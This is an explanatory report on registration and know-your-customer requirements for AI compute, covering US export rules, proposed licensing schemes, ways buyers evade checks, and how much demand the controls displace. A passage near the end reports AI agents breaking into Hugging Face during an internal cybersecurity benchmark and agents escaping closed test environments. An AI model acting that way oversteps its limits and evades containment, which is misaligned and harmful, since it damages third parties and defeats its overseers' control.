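# Registration requirements for AI computing power and their effect on unauthorised use

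## Computing power for AI and who supplies it

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of specialised chips to carry out the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Building the most capable models takes a lot of it, and several laws and proposals would let only registered or approved developers buy or rent compute above some threshold. Supporters hope this requirement will keep compute from people who should not have it, while sceptics expect those people to use smugglers or data centres in other countries. How well registration works depends partly on the hardware and on the few companies that make and own it.

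### Chips, clusters and rented time

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. The usual reference model is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. It has one logic die, the piece of silicon that calculates, and five stacks of fast memory that feed it numbers. The H200 of 2024 has the same die with six stacks of better memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the think tank Institute for Progress. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia at the time, said sales of this generation outside China had reached 4 million chips and $100 billion by October 2025. That is about $25,000 a chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, uses this figure in its *Methodology* to check its own price estimates.

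Developers rarely use a chip on its own. A standard server holds eight H100s with processors and networking, and costs perhaps 38% more than the eight chips alone. Newer rack-sized systems hold 72 chips and sell for around $3 million. Nvidia seems to assemble only a minority of these servers itself. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro build or sell the rest, so the first company to receive a chip is often not the one that will use it.

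A cluster is any number of chips that work together as a single system, nearly always in one data centre because communication over distance takes time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s. Its servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Many AI developers rent computing power from a cloud provider, a company that keeps the chips in its own data centre and sells time on them. The customer sends instructions over a network and gets results back. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent the vast majority of their computing power this way, with OpenAI renting mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

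Developers use this compute for training and inference. In training, software processes huge quantities of text or images and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for a long time. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one running copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but all the copies together use a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference.

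A rule with a computing-power threshold can catch a party that trains a large model from scratch, but it is much less likely to catch one that runs a few copies of a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Units of measurement

The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, measures speed.) Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. The H100 chip has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to the glossary of the website Computing Power. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 3,200 chips a year, or 20,000 chips two months. Real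 clusters run below their top speed, so the job would take longer.

Stocks of AI chips are commonly measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's value in this unit by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, so an H200 counts as exactly one H100, although its memory makes it better for running models.

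US export rules use a third measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP). To find it, take the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplication by bits puts different number formats on one footing: a chip that handles 8-bit numbers typically does so about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the product comes out much the same. For the H100:

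989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

That agrees with *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, which gives 15,840 for the H200. The two chips have the same processing performance, according to the Institute for Progress.

The rules combine TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. For a sufficiently dense chip, the restrictions begin at a TPP of 1,600, which the H100 exceeds almost tenfold. For less dense chips they begin at 2,400, according to the summary by Chiao (2023) in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*. Nvidia's H20, a reduced chip for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Nvidia designed it to fall just below the 2,400 threshold so that it would comply with the rules.

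Under the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, an exporter calculates a shipment's aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of every chip in it. A November 2026 rule on rented compute sets a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP. This equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the conversion from TechCrunch.

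### Why compute looks easier to control than data or algorithms

Computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Once data or algorithms are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and no authority can recall them. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip is a physical object that only one party can use at a time, and whoever holds it can shut out everyone else, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Officials can count chips and look up their speed on a data sheet. They can also find large clusters fairly easily, because the data centres that house them cover the area of several football fields and need their own power arrangements.

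Sastry and colleagues set out this argument at length and compare compute with uranium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* follows much the same reasoning and concludes that a government could require developers to register before a provider lets them use compute on a large scale.

The argument is good, but it needs two qualifications when the question is who gets to use the chips. First, an inspector who finds a data centre still doesn't know whose model is running inside. The operator would have to report that, as Sastry and colleagues concede, and such reporting raises privacy problems. Second, only whoever physically holds a chip can directly exclude people from using it. A regulator can exclude them only through its authority over that holder, and loses this power when the chip passes to someone who doesn't care about the rule. Uranium has the same weakness,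 but chips, unlike uranium, are also rented out by the hour.

### Few makers and too few chips

The other half of the case is that a regulator would have to deal with only a few companies. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total for the five chip designers in Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google followed with 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei were far behind. Older sources often give Nvidia more than 90%, but that figure covers only graphics processors for data centres, the type of chip Nvidia makes, and so leaves out Google's TPUs.

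Supply is more concentrated further up the supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. TSMC also makes Google's chips, the main alternative to Nvidia's, through orders placed by Google's partner Broadcom. To print the finest patterns onto silicon, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces.

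Ownership of AI compute is a little more spread out, but it is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures don't measure shares of the rental market, since Meta has no cloud business and Google keeps much of its compute for its own models and products. Epoch AI is nearly certain that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest AI clouds, but gives no share for each.

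A registration requirement would probably be easy to apply to the big five. The remaining 29% of computing power is harder to cover because it is spread across smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and a large group of owners that Epoch AI can only label "Other".

Users are even more numerous. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of compute, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) used about 6.1 million, based on the sum of the median estimates in Epoch AI's survey of users. A list of only these five developers would therefore leave out the users of well over half of the world's AI compute. These figures date quickly, because global capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according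 to an Epoch AI estimate summarised in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026).

Chips are scarce despite that growth because demand has grown faster. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used in notable training runs doubled about every six months, while performance per dollar took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by using ever larger clusters. Factories cannot increase chip production fast enough to keep up. New entrants face very high barriers (the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop), and successive generations of chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity.

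A 2026 analysis by the Institute for Progress estimates that producing 100,000 H200s for China could delay roughly 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which use the same memory. The estimate assumes that the supply of that memory cannot grow, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

Chip scarcity makes a registration requirement easier for sellers to follow, because they lose little by refusing a customer when others are waiting for the same chip. But it also weakens the requirement, because a refused customer has few other suppliers and may well offer more than the list price to anyone who already has a chip.

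### Where a supplier can check the buyer

Someone can ask who the customer is at two points, when a company sells a chip and when a company rents out time on it.

Checking buyers at the point of sale is cheap to run because there are few sellers, but the check happens only once. After delivery the seller has little control over the chip, and the buyer on the invoice may be a server assembler or a reseller with customers of its own. A rule on sales alone would also miss much of the industry. It would seldom apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, because they have mostly not bought the chips themselves.

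A provider that rents out computing power can keep checking a customer for as long as the rental lasts. Because it keeps the chips, it can also cut off access at any time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers can tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it has used, from information they mostly already have, without looking at the customer's data. It proposes that providers keep records, verify what customers do and act against violations. These measures depend on the regulator being able to reach the provider and on the provider wanting to comply. A registration requirement can apply at either point or at both.

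### US export rules since October 2022

Most of the recent evidence on what happens to refused buyers comes from US controls on China. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has required a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. BIS refuses licences for the chips by default. In October 2023, it tightened the limits with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which ended legal sales of the first chips that Nvidia had scaled down for Chinese customers. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The limits have since been both tightened and loosened. Nvidia's H20 needed a licence from April 2025, the US government decided in December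 2025 to allow exports of Nvidia's H200, and the rule of November 2026 extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

These rules sort buyers by country and by the location of their headquarters. An approved list would judge developers individually and would have to refuse some at home as well as abroad. Police and courts at home would help enforce those refusals. Chinese police and courts do not help enforce the export rules, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China. China is therefore a hard test of exclusion, because the excluded buyers are rich and beyond the reach of the law that excludes them. A domestic register might reasonably be expected to let fewer excluded buyers through.

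## What registration and approval require of a buyer

Rules called "registration" vary widely in what they require of a buyer. The mildest only require the buyer to fill in a form. Under the strictest, the government has already decided who may have large amounts of compute, and no one else can get it. To compare these rules, suppose a new company wants to rent 20,000 H100s for two months, which at top speed is enough for a training run of about 10^26 operations.

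### Notification, identification, licence and list

Under a notification requirement, a company tells an authority about its plans and can then go ahead without anyone's agreement. Executive Order 14110 worked this way while it was in force. Such a rule stops only those who would rather drop their plans than tell the government about them.

An identification requirement makes the supplier find out who the customer is before providing any compute. In this know-your-customer (KYC) check, the new company would have to produce its incorporation papers and name its owners, and the cloud provider would compare these with official registers and lists of barred parties. A customer who passes gets the compute, and the government may never learn of the deal.

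If a licence is required, the company gets nothing until an authority agrees. Anyone may apply, and the authority may attach conditions or withdraw the licence later. The severity of a licence requirement depends on how the authority decides. It is close to a ban for Chinese buyers of advanced AI chips, whom BIS refuses by default.

With a closed approved list, the authority names the permitted developers in advance. The cloud provider refuses a new company that isn't on the list, however harmless its project and however good its paperwork. A licensing system can become a closed list, for example if the authority licenses five developers and then stops reading applications.

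A quota limits amounts and may not restrict who can buy. The US Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, sets a yearly ceiling on the production of controlled substances, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes similar ceilings for AI chips. Monitoring covers what a customer computes after getting access, which a provider may not know even when it knows who the customer is. Identity checks therefore help against excluded parties but do little about an approved developer who uses the computing power for an excluded purpose.

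The form of the requirement also affects how many people have a reason to get around it. Under a notification rule, only the few who need secrecy have one, while under a closed list, so does every developer who wants a lot of compute and isn't on it.

### Identity checks at the cloud provider

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that companies that rent out AI compute, mainly the large cloud providers, take on duties similar to those of US banks. Banks must verify their customers' identities, identify the people behind a company, watch accounts for odd behaviour and report what looks suspicious.

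Their scheme applies above a threshold, which they set in total operations. Providers can work out a customer's total from the chip-hours on its bill. Egan and Heim suggest starting at about the level of GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts its training run at 2 × 10^25 operations. An H100 at top speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, which gives:

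2 × 10^25 ÷ 3.6 × 10^18 ≈ 5.6 million chip-hours

A customer with 4,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about two months. Egan and Heim want warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this customer would reach after roughly 29 and 47 days. If the customer reaches the threshold before the provider completes the check, the provider should end access.

They expect most checks to happen much earlier than that, because thousands of chips are hard to get without booking ahead and an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves a sales team. They also expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, so their total use may be two to four times what the final run used. A provider that counts every hour will therefore err on the side of caution, since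 its customers will reach the threshold early.

The check covers the company's registration, its directors and board members, and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would verify these details against government registers and ask in broad terms what the compute is for. If the customer sublets the compute, the provider may have to check the subtenants too. The provider would then watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as a training job from a customer who had asked for capacity to run a finished model.

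Most of this information would stay with the provider. The government would define a high-risk profile, and the provider would report the customers who match it. Possible grounds include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain US goods
- strong ties to a country of concern
- money from an unclear source
- a request for much more compute than today's leading models take

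The provider could cut off a customer who fails the check, and the government could order it to pause or stop service to anyone who breaks the scheme's rules. Egan and Heim also want BIS to require a licence before anyone on the Entity List gets compute above the threshold. So the scheme mainly requires identification, adds a narrow licence requirement, and would refuse few people. Egan and Heim advise against barring all Chinese customers from the cloud, partly because China would then build its own capacity or find access elsewhere.

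### How customers might evade the check

Egan and Heim draw their main warning about evasion from banking. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by splitting their money across accounts and days to stay under the threshold. Regulators did not enforce this rule from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers.

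A developer could do much the same by breaking a large project into pieces that each stay below the threshold, or by renting from several providers at once. Providers would have to share information to catch this, which US competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim point to a cryptographic method, private set intersection, that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. They also suggest officials could investigate shell companies directly, since so few customers want this much compute.

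Splitting is probably harder for an AI developer than for a money launderer. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, but ten separate clusters train a model less well than one cluster with fast connections. The single cluster's advantage is shrinking, however. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind trained models across sites with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed and got comparable results.

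Egan and Heim acknowledge two other weaknesses. Providers can ask customers what the compute is for but will often struggle to verify the answers, especially since some sell "confidential" computing, which prevents them from seeing a customer's data. And if the United States acts alone, customers who care about privacy may move to providers in countries with looser rules. As a remedy, they propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes the names of countries that fail to meet them.

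### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a later paper by Heim and other colleagues, describes the provider's part in more detail. In it, providers have four roles. They keep records, verify what customers do, enforce the rules, and act as securers, who protect AI systems and the infrastructure they run on.

A notification or identification requirement strictly needs only record keeping. A licence or a closed list also needs somebody to turn away customers who lack approval. In their case study of Executive Order 14110, Heim and colleagues find that the United States was starting with record keeping and had yet to add verification and enforcement. They also identify a tension between confidentiality and risk reduction that grows with the provider's role. A customer may accept its cloud provider keeping records on it for the government, but object to the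 provider inspecting its work and deciding whether that work may continue.

### The proposed US rule for cloud providers

The US government had by then proposed a similar rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on 29 January 2024, would make US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. It was originally aimed at hackers who rented US servers under temporary registrations, sometimes through foreign resellers who might not track who their customers were, and moved quickly to new servers after an attack. At the time, cloud companies normally asked a new customer for little more than an email address and a means of payment.

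The proposed identity check has no compute threshold, so it would cover a foreign customer renting one server as well as one renting 20,000 chips. US providers would also have to make sure their foreign resellers ran the same checks, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). A provider would need a procedure for deciding when to close or restrict an account whose owner it couldn't verify, and would have to keep identity records for two years after the account was closed or last used, as the National Law Review explains.

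A second part would require providers to report to the Commerce Department whenever a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department would decide which technical features make a model large enough to count.

The third part would let the Commerce Secretary, after an investigation, prohibit or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for customers from a country with many users or resellers involved in cyberattacks. This works like the reverse of an approved list, since everyone may rent until the government excludes them. The Secretary could also exempt providers that follow good security practice.

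BIS had asked for comments on an earlier outline of the rule in 2021 and received 21. Some commenters thought the rule would fail because malicious users know how to avoid identity checks. Others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies if they feared exclusion. Both predictions came from interested parties, and the BIS summary gives no data to support them. An investigator might still find a hacker who uses a false identity with a US provider, but the rule doesn't reach a customer who moves to a foreign one.

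The proposal seems to have stalled. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. The identity checks for direct customers rest on an older order, which Trump issued in January 2021. In September 2025 Al Ramiah and colleagues still described the rule as a proposal. Even if BIS had adopted the rule, it would have provided little evidence of how registration works within the United States, because it did not apply to American customers.

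### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US came closest to an approved list with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 15 January 2025. The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, but eased that requirement depending on the buyer's location and identity. The bureau presented the exceptions as a way to help exports to destinations that raised no security concerns.

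The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers. The top tier had 18 members, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) notes that the top tier left out many friendly countries, including Iceland, Israel and much of the EU. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained subject to the older restrictions. The rule set national chip allocations for countries in between.

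Small buyers could each receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to the National Law Review (2026).

Under the Diffusion Rule, larger buyers could seek approval as validated end users, which are operators that BIS has vetted in advance and that can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Universal validated end users could build in many countries, within limits on where they placed their computing power. National validated end users were subject to a cap for each country, so an approved operator could still run out of quota. Both had to meet conditions on security and access.

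The rule also indirectly covered rented compute. It made the weights of certain advanced models a controlled item, so sending them abroad could require a licence. It also presumed that some cloud services would lead to an unlicensed export of such weights. A provider that let a Chinese developer train a large model on its chips could therefore break the export rules without shipping anything.

None of this applied in practice. Buyers and sellers had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and promised a replacement. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, notes in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the old text stayed in the regulations in the meantime. In May 2026, GAO found that the announcement was itself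 a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally ended the earlier rule in November 2026, when it released its remote-access rule. The new rule removes the country tiers, the control on model weights and the special status for data centres, but keeps a general programme for validated end users, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Under the new rule, BIS also expects chip sellers to obtain a foreign data centre's customer checks, so the identity check has returned, now as a duty on exporters.

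Nobody ever had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, so researchers can study its design but have no evidence of where refused buyers would have gone. The four months between its publication and the announcement of its rescission don't provide that evidence either, because buyers then had a strong incentive to order early and little incentive to smuggle.

### Registering clusters and licensing developers

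Researchers have proposed stricter schemes than any government has tried. Belfield would allow large amounts of compute only to developers who accept oversight. His threshold is a training run of 10^26 operations, which he expects regulators to raise over time so that it still covers only a few companies. At first, a developer would only have to notify the government before such a run. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need advance approval, as rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments do. A company that refused to comply would not be allowed to gather enough advanced chips for the run.

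The national regulator would decide who qualifies. In Belfield's longer plan, an International AI Agency would check the national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. A developer could then lose access because of its own conduct or because its country's system was not certified.

Belfield's main worry about evasion is a secret training run. He suggests that the largest data centres report regularly and, later on, be inspected. Auditors might also send short cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run, and the auditor learns only that it is in use. The puzzles help only with data centres that the auditor knows about.

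His plan depends on the most advanced AI continuing to need more and more compute, which would leave perhaps five to ten companies to regulate. He accepts that the case for the plan becomes much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let others do the same work with less concentrated hardware.

Al Ramiah and colleagues go further by seeking the power to halt the training of the most powerful models. They mention 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster as typical limits in other proposals. About 100,000 H100s running at top speed would reach the second limit. They would have experts revise the limits regularly, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute.

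Cloud providers would verify each large customer's identity and project, and only approved users would get the compute needed to train the most advanced models. An international body would keep a registry of chip factories, their output and their sales. Because user records and chip records would be kept separately, an inspector would have to combine them to find out who was using which hardware.

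The plan would also restrict chips that a buyer already has. Each chip would be licensed for a set number of operations, after which the owner would need a new licence from the authority. The chip would enforce this limit itself, even without an internet connection. The authority could then cut off a developer who already owns the hardware, which a check at the point of sale can't do. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version in firmware, the software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Stronger versions would need new hardware and several years of research.

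They name task splitting as a risk for several of these measures. If a limit applies to each chip or each cluster, a developer can divide a large run into many small ones that all comply. They propose auditing use across sites and also limiting the size of clusters. They also warn that people may forge licences.

One response to splitting is to set the threshold so low that the pieces need registration too. Scher and colleagues (2025) would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so an owner could have two standard H100 servers without registering, but not three. Sixteen H100s at top speed would need about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations, so no single cluster of this size could realistically exceed Belfield's limit. The low threshold makes more sense as protection against people who assemble a large run from small clusters. But it would also require many owners who have nothing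 to do with advanced AI to register, and hardware worth roughly half a million dollars is much easier to hide than a large data centre.

The table compares the schemes for which the power to exclude is reasonably clear.

| Scheme | Point of control | Threshold | Identity check | Power to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Cloud rental | Total operations, at first near GPT-4's level | Company, directors, owners and broad purpose | Provider ends access if the check is incomplete; government can order a stop |
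| Proposed US cloud rule, 2024 | Rental from US providers and their foreign resellers | None for identity; large AI training for reports | Every foreign customer | Provider can close unverified accounts; Commerce Department can bar or restrict accounts |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Mainly chip exports | 26.9 million TPP per customer a year without a licence | Vetting of validated end users | Government can stop future exports but not recall delivered chips |
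| Belfield | Large concentrations of chips and large training runs | 10^26 operations | Notification, later risk assessment and perhaps approval | Regulator can halt a run or deny the developer chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip production, sale, rental and use | Adjustable; 10^25 operations as an example | Identity and declared project | Provider denies access; authority declines to renew a chip's licence |

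## Unauthorised use, displacement and the case that controls only move demand

All of these schemes refuse compute to somebody. Whether they work depends on what the refused party does next and how approved developers use their compute.

### Four kinds of unauthorised use

Unauthorised use is the use of compute by a party the rules exclude, or by an approved party for a purpose the rules exclude. The simplest case is an excluded developer that runs its own work on compute it shouldn't have, such as smuggled chips or machines rented from a provider that doesn't check its customers. Registration requirements mainly target this case.

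An approved party can also act as a front, getting compute and passing it on to someone who would have been refused. Its papers are in order, so the supplier has to find out who owns the company and who ends up using the chips. The US rule of November 2026 covers access through an intermediary for this reason, according to the National Law Review. BIS also expects foreign data centres to check whether their customers have direct or indirect owners in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule's preamble expresses concern that a company could otherwise escape the rule by restructuring or spinning off a unit, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

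Requiring more information at registration wouldn't help against theft, because a thief who takes over an approved developer's cloud account looks to the provider like a customer it has already checked. Better security at the developer and the provider would help. An approved list could make theft more attractive, because listed developers' accounts become more valuable once nobody else can get compute.

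Lastly, an approved developer may use its own compute for something the rules forbid, such as training a model to carry out cyberattacks. No identity check would reveal this.

Displacement only concerns people who lose access to computing power. A rule could therefore displace no demand and still leave a lot of unauthorised use, for example by developers that misuse chips they were allowed to buy.

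### Two hard examples

Suppose a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre. Until November 2026 this appeared to be lawful. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. A new rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already provided significant compute to such customers then had 90 days to get a licence if they wanted to continue, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A permitted rental could therefore become unauthorised without any change in the chips, the customer or the work.

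The date of the change is in dispute. BIS now maintains that these rentals have been illegal since 2023 if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. WilmerHale also doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for everything in the new rule, because the bureau earlier backed a bill to give it such powers and Congress hasn't passed it.

A researcher who counts unauthorised use must therefore apply one version of the rule to the whole period. Otherwise the count jumps on 19 November even if nobody's behaviour has changed. The example also shows that displacement need not involve lawbreaking. A company that couldn't buy chips in 2024 and rented them in Malaysia had moved its demand to another channel, whether or not it broke a rule. BIS (2026) similarly describes the purpose of the new rule as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing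 restrictions.

The other hard example involves developers that any list would include. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools.) Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped from closed test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

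The agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, but it is less clear that OpenAI's compute was put to unauthorised use. If approval to use compute comes with a ban on breaking into other people's systems, and developers are responsible for what their software does, then an approved developer's compute was used for a forbidden purpose. That would not be the case if the rule covered only uses the developer intended. The broader rule seems better, because the victim suffers the same break-in whatever the developer intended.

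On both readings, no list of approved developers would have stopped it, because OpenAI would have passed every identity check. Egan and Heim leave open whether large technology companies should keep the same records about their in-house compute as cloud providers keep about their customers. Such records might have helped investigators work out afterwards what the agents had done, but they wouldn't have kept the agents out of Hugging Face.

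### The displacement rate

The displacement rate is the share of the use stopped in the controlled channel that reappears elsewhere. Suppose suppliers refuse 100 units of compute to excluded parties under a new rule. The excluded parties then get 30 units from diverted chips and 25 units from rented machines abroad:

(30 + 25) ÷ 100 = 55%

The displacement rate is 55% and the net reduction is 45 units. Each unit should be an amount of use, such as one H100-equivalent running for a year, because a smuggled chip sitting in a crate does no computing.

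The 100 in this calculation is hard to estimate because it stands for what excluded parties would have used without the rule. Demand for compute grows so fast that their use in the year before the rule is a poor guide. Suppose they used 100 units that year and would have used 300 the year after, all from suppliers that now refuse them. With the rule in force, they get 165 units by other routes. That is 45% less than the 300 units they would otherwise have used, and the displacement rate is again 55%. Comparing the 165 units with the previous year's use would make the rule look useless, because use rose by 65%.

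The opposite mistake is to attribute all activity in the other channel to the rule. In the original example, if 10 of the 25 rented units belong to a company that always planned to rent abroad because its customers are there, the rule displaced 45 units and the net reduction is 55.

Nobody can observe the world without the rule, so criminologists, who have studied displacement for decades, compare the target area with places that the measure didn't touch. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, developed a standard measure for this, the weighted displacement quotient. It uses the number of crimes in the target area (A), in a surrounding zone to which crime might move (B) and in a control area further off (C):

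change in B/C ÷ change in A/C

Suppose crimes in the target area fall from 200 to 140 and those in the surrounding zone rise from 100 to 115, while the control area stays at 1,000. The quotient is 0.015 ÷ −0.06 = −0.25. The minus sign means crime rose nearby as it fell in the target area, and the 0.25 means the rise was a quarter as large as the fall. A positive quotient would mean crime fell in both places.

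To do the same for compute, a researcher would need a control group of developers who resemble the refused ones but aren't subject to the rule. US controls apply to China as a whole, so hardly any such group exists there. A domestic register with a sharp threshold might provide one, since developers just below the threshold would remain free to buy.

### What research on crime has found

When the police or a property owner makes a crime harder to commit, offenders may go to another place, wait for another time, change their method, choose another target or turn to a different offence. If the police arrest an offender, someone else may take their place.

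Crime sometimes also falls in places that a measure doesn't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. This can happen because offenders don't know how far the measure reaches and overestimate the risk (deterrence), or because they decide the remaining opportunities aren't worth the trouble (discouragement). A registration requirement might have a similar effect if buyers who had been refused wrongly assumed that every supplier checks its customers, or if suppliers outside the rule began to check theirs anyway.

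*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) provides the main evidence on how often displacement and diffusion happen. It reviews evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures that remove opportunities for crime, such as better locks or identity checks. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 looked at displacement or diffusion, and these contained 574 separate examinations. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each examination was consistent with either effect. Displacement appeared in 26% of examinations and diffusion in 27%.

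The table shows the results for each type of displacement, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, next to what that type might look like for compute. The counts in the table add up to 572, two short of the review's total. The review has no count for new offenders.

| What changes | Possible equivalent for compute | Examinations | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
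|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Renting in a country without the rule | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | Stealing a finished model instead of training one | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Buying a chip that the rule doesn't cover | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | Setting up a front company or splitting an order | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | Ordering before the rule takes effect | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| Offender | A new smuggler replacing one in prison | – | – | – |

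The 26% is the share of examinations that found any sign of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. A project that moved nearly all of the crime therefore counts the same as one that moved a little. Guerette and Bowers could compare the amount of crime that moved with the amount prevented in only 13 of the studies. On average, less crime moved than was prevented in those studies, so the projects still reduced crime overall.

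Other reviews mostly agree. Eck's 1993 review found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies. Hesseling's 1994 review was less reassuring, because only 40% of its 55 studies reported no displacement and the rest reported some. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) concluded that policing aimed at particular areas doesn't inevitably push crime into others. Most such studies only look at nearby streets, but *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

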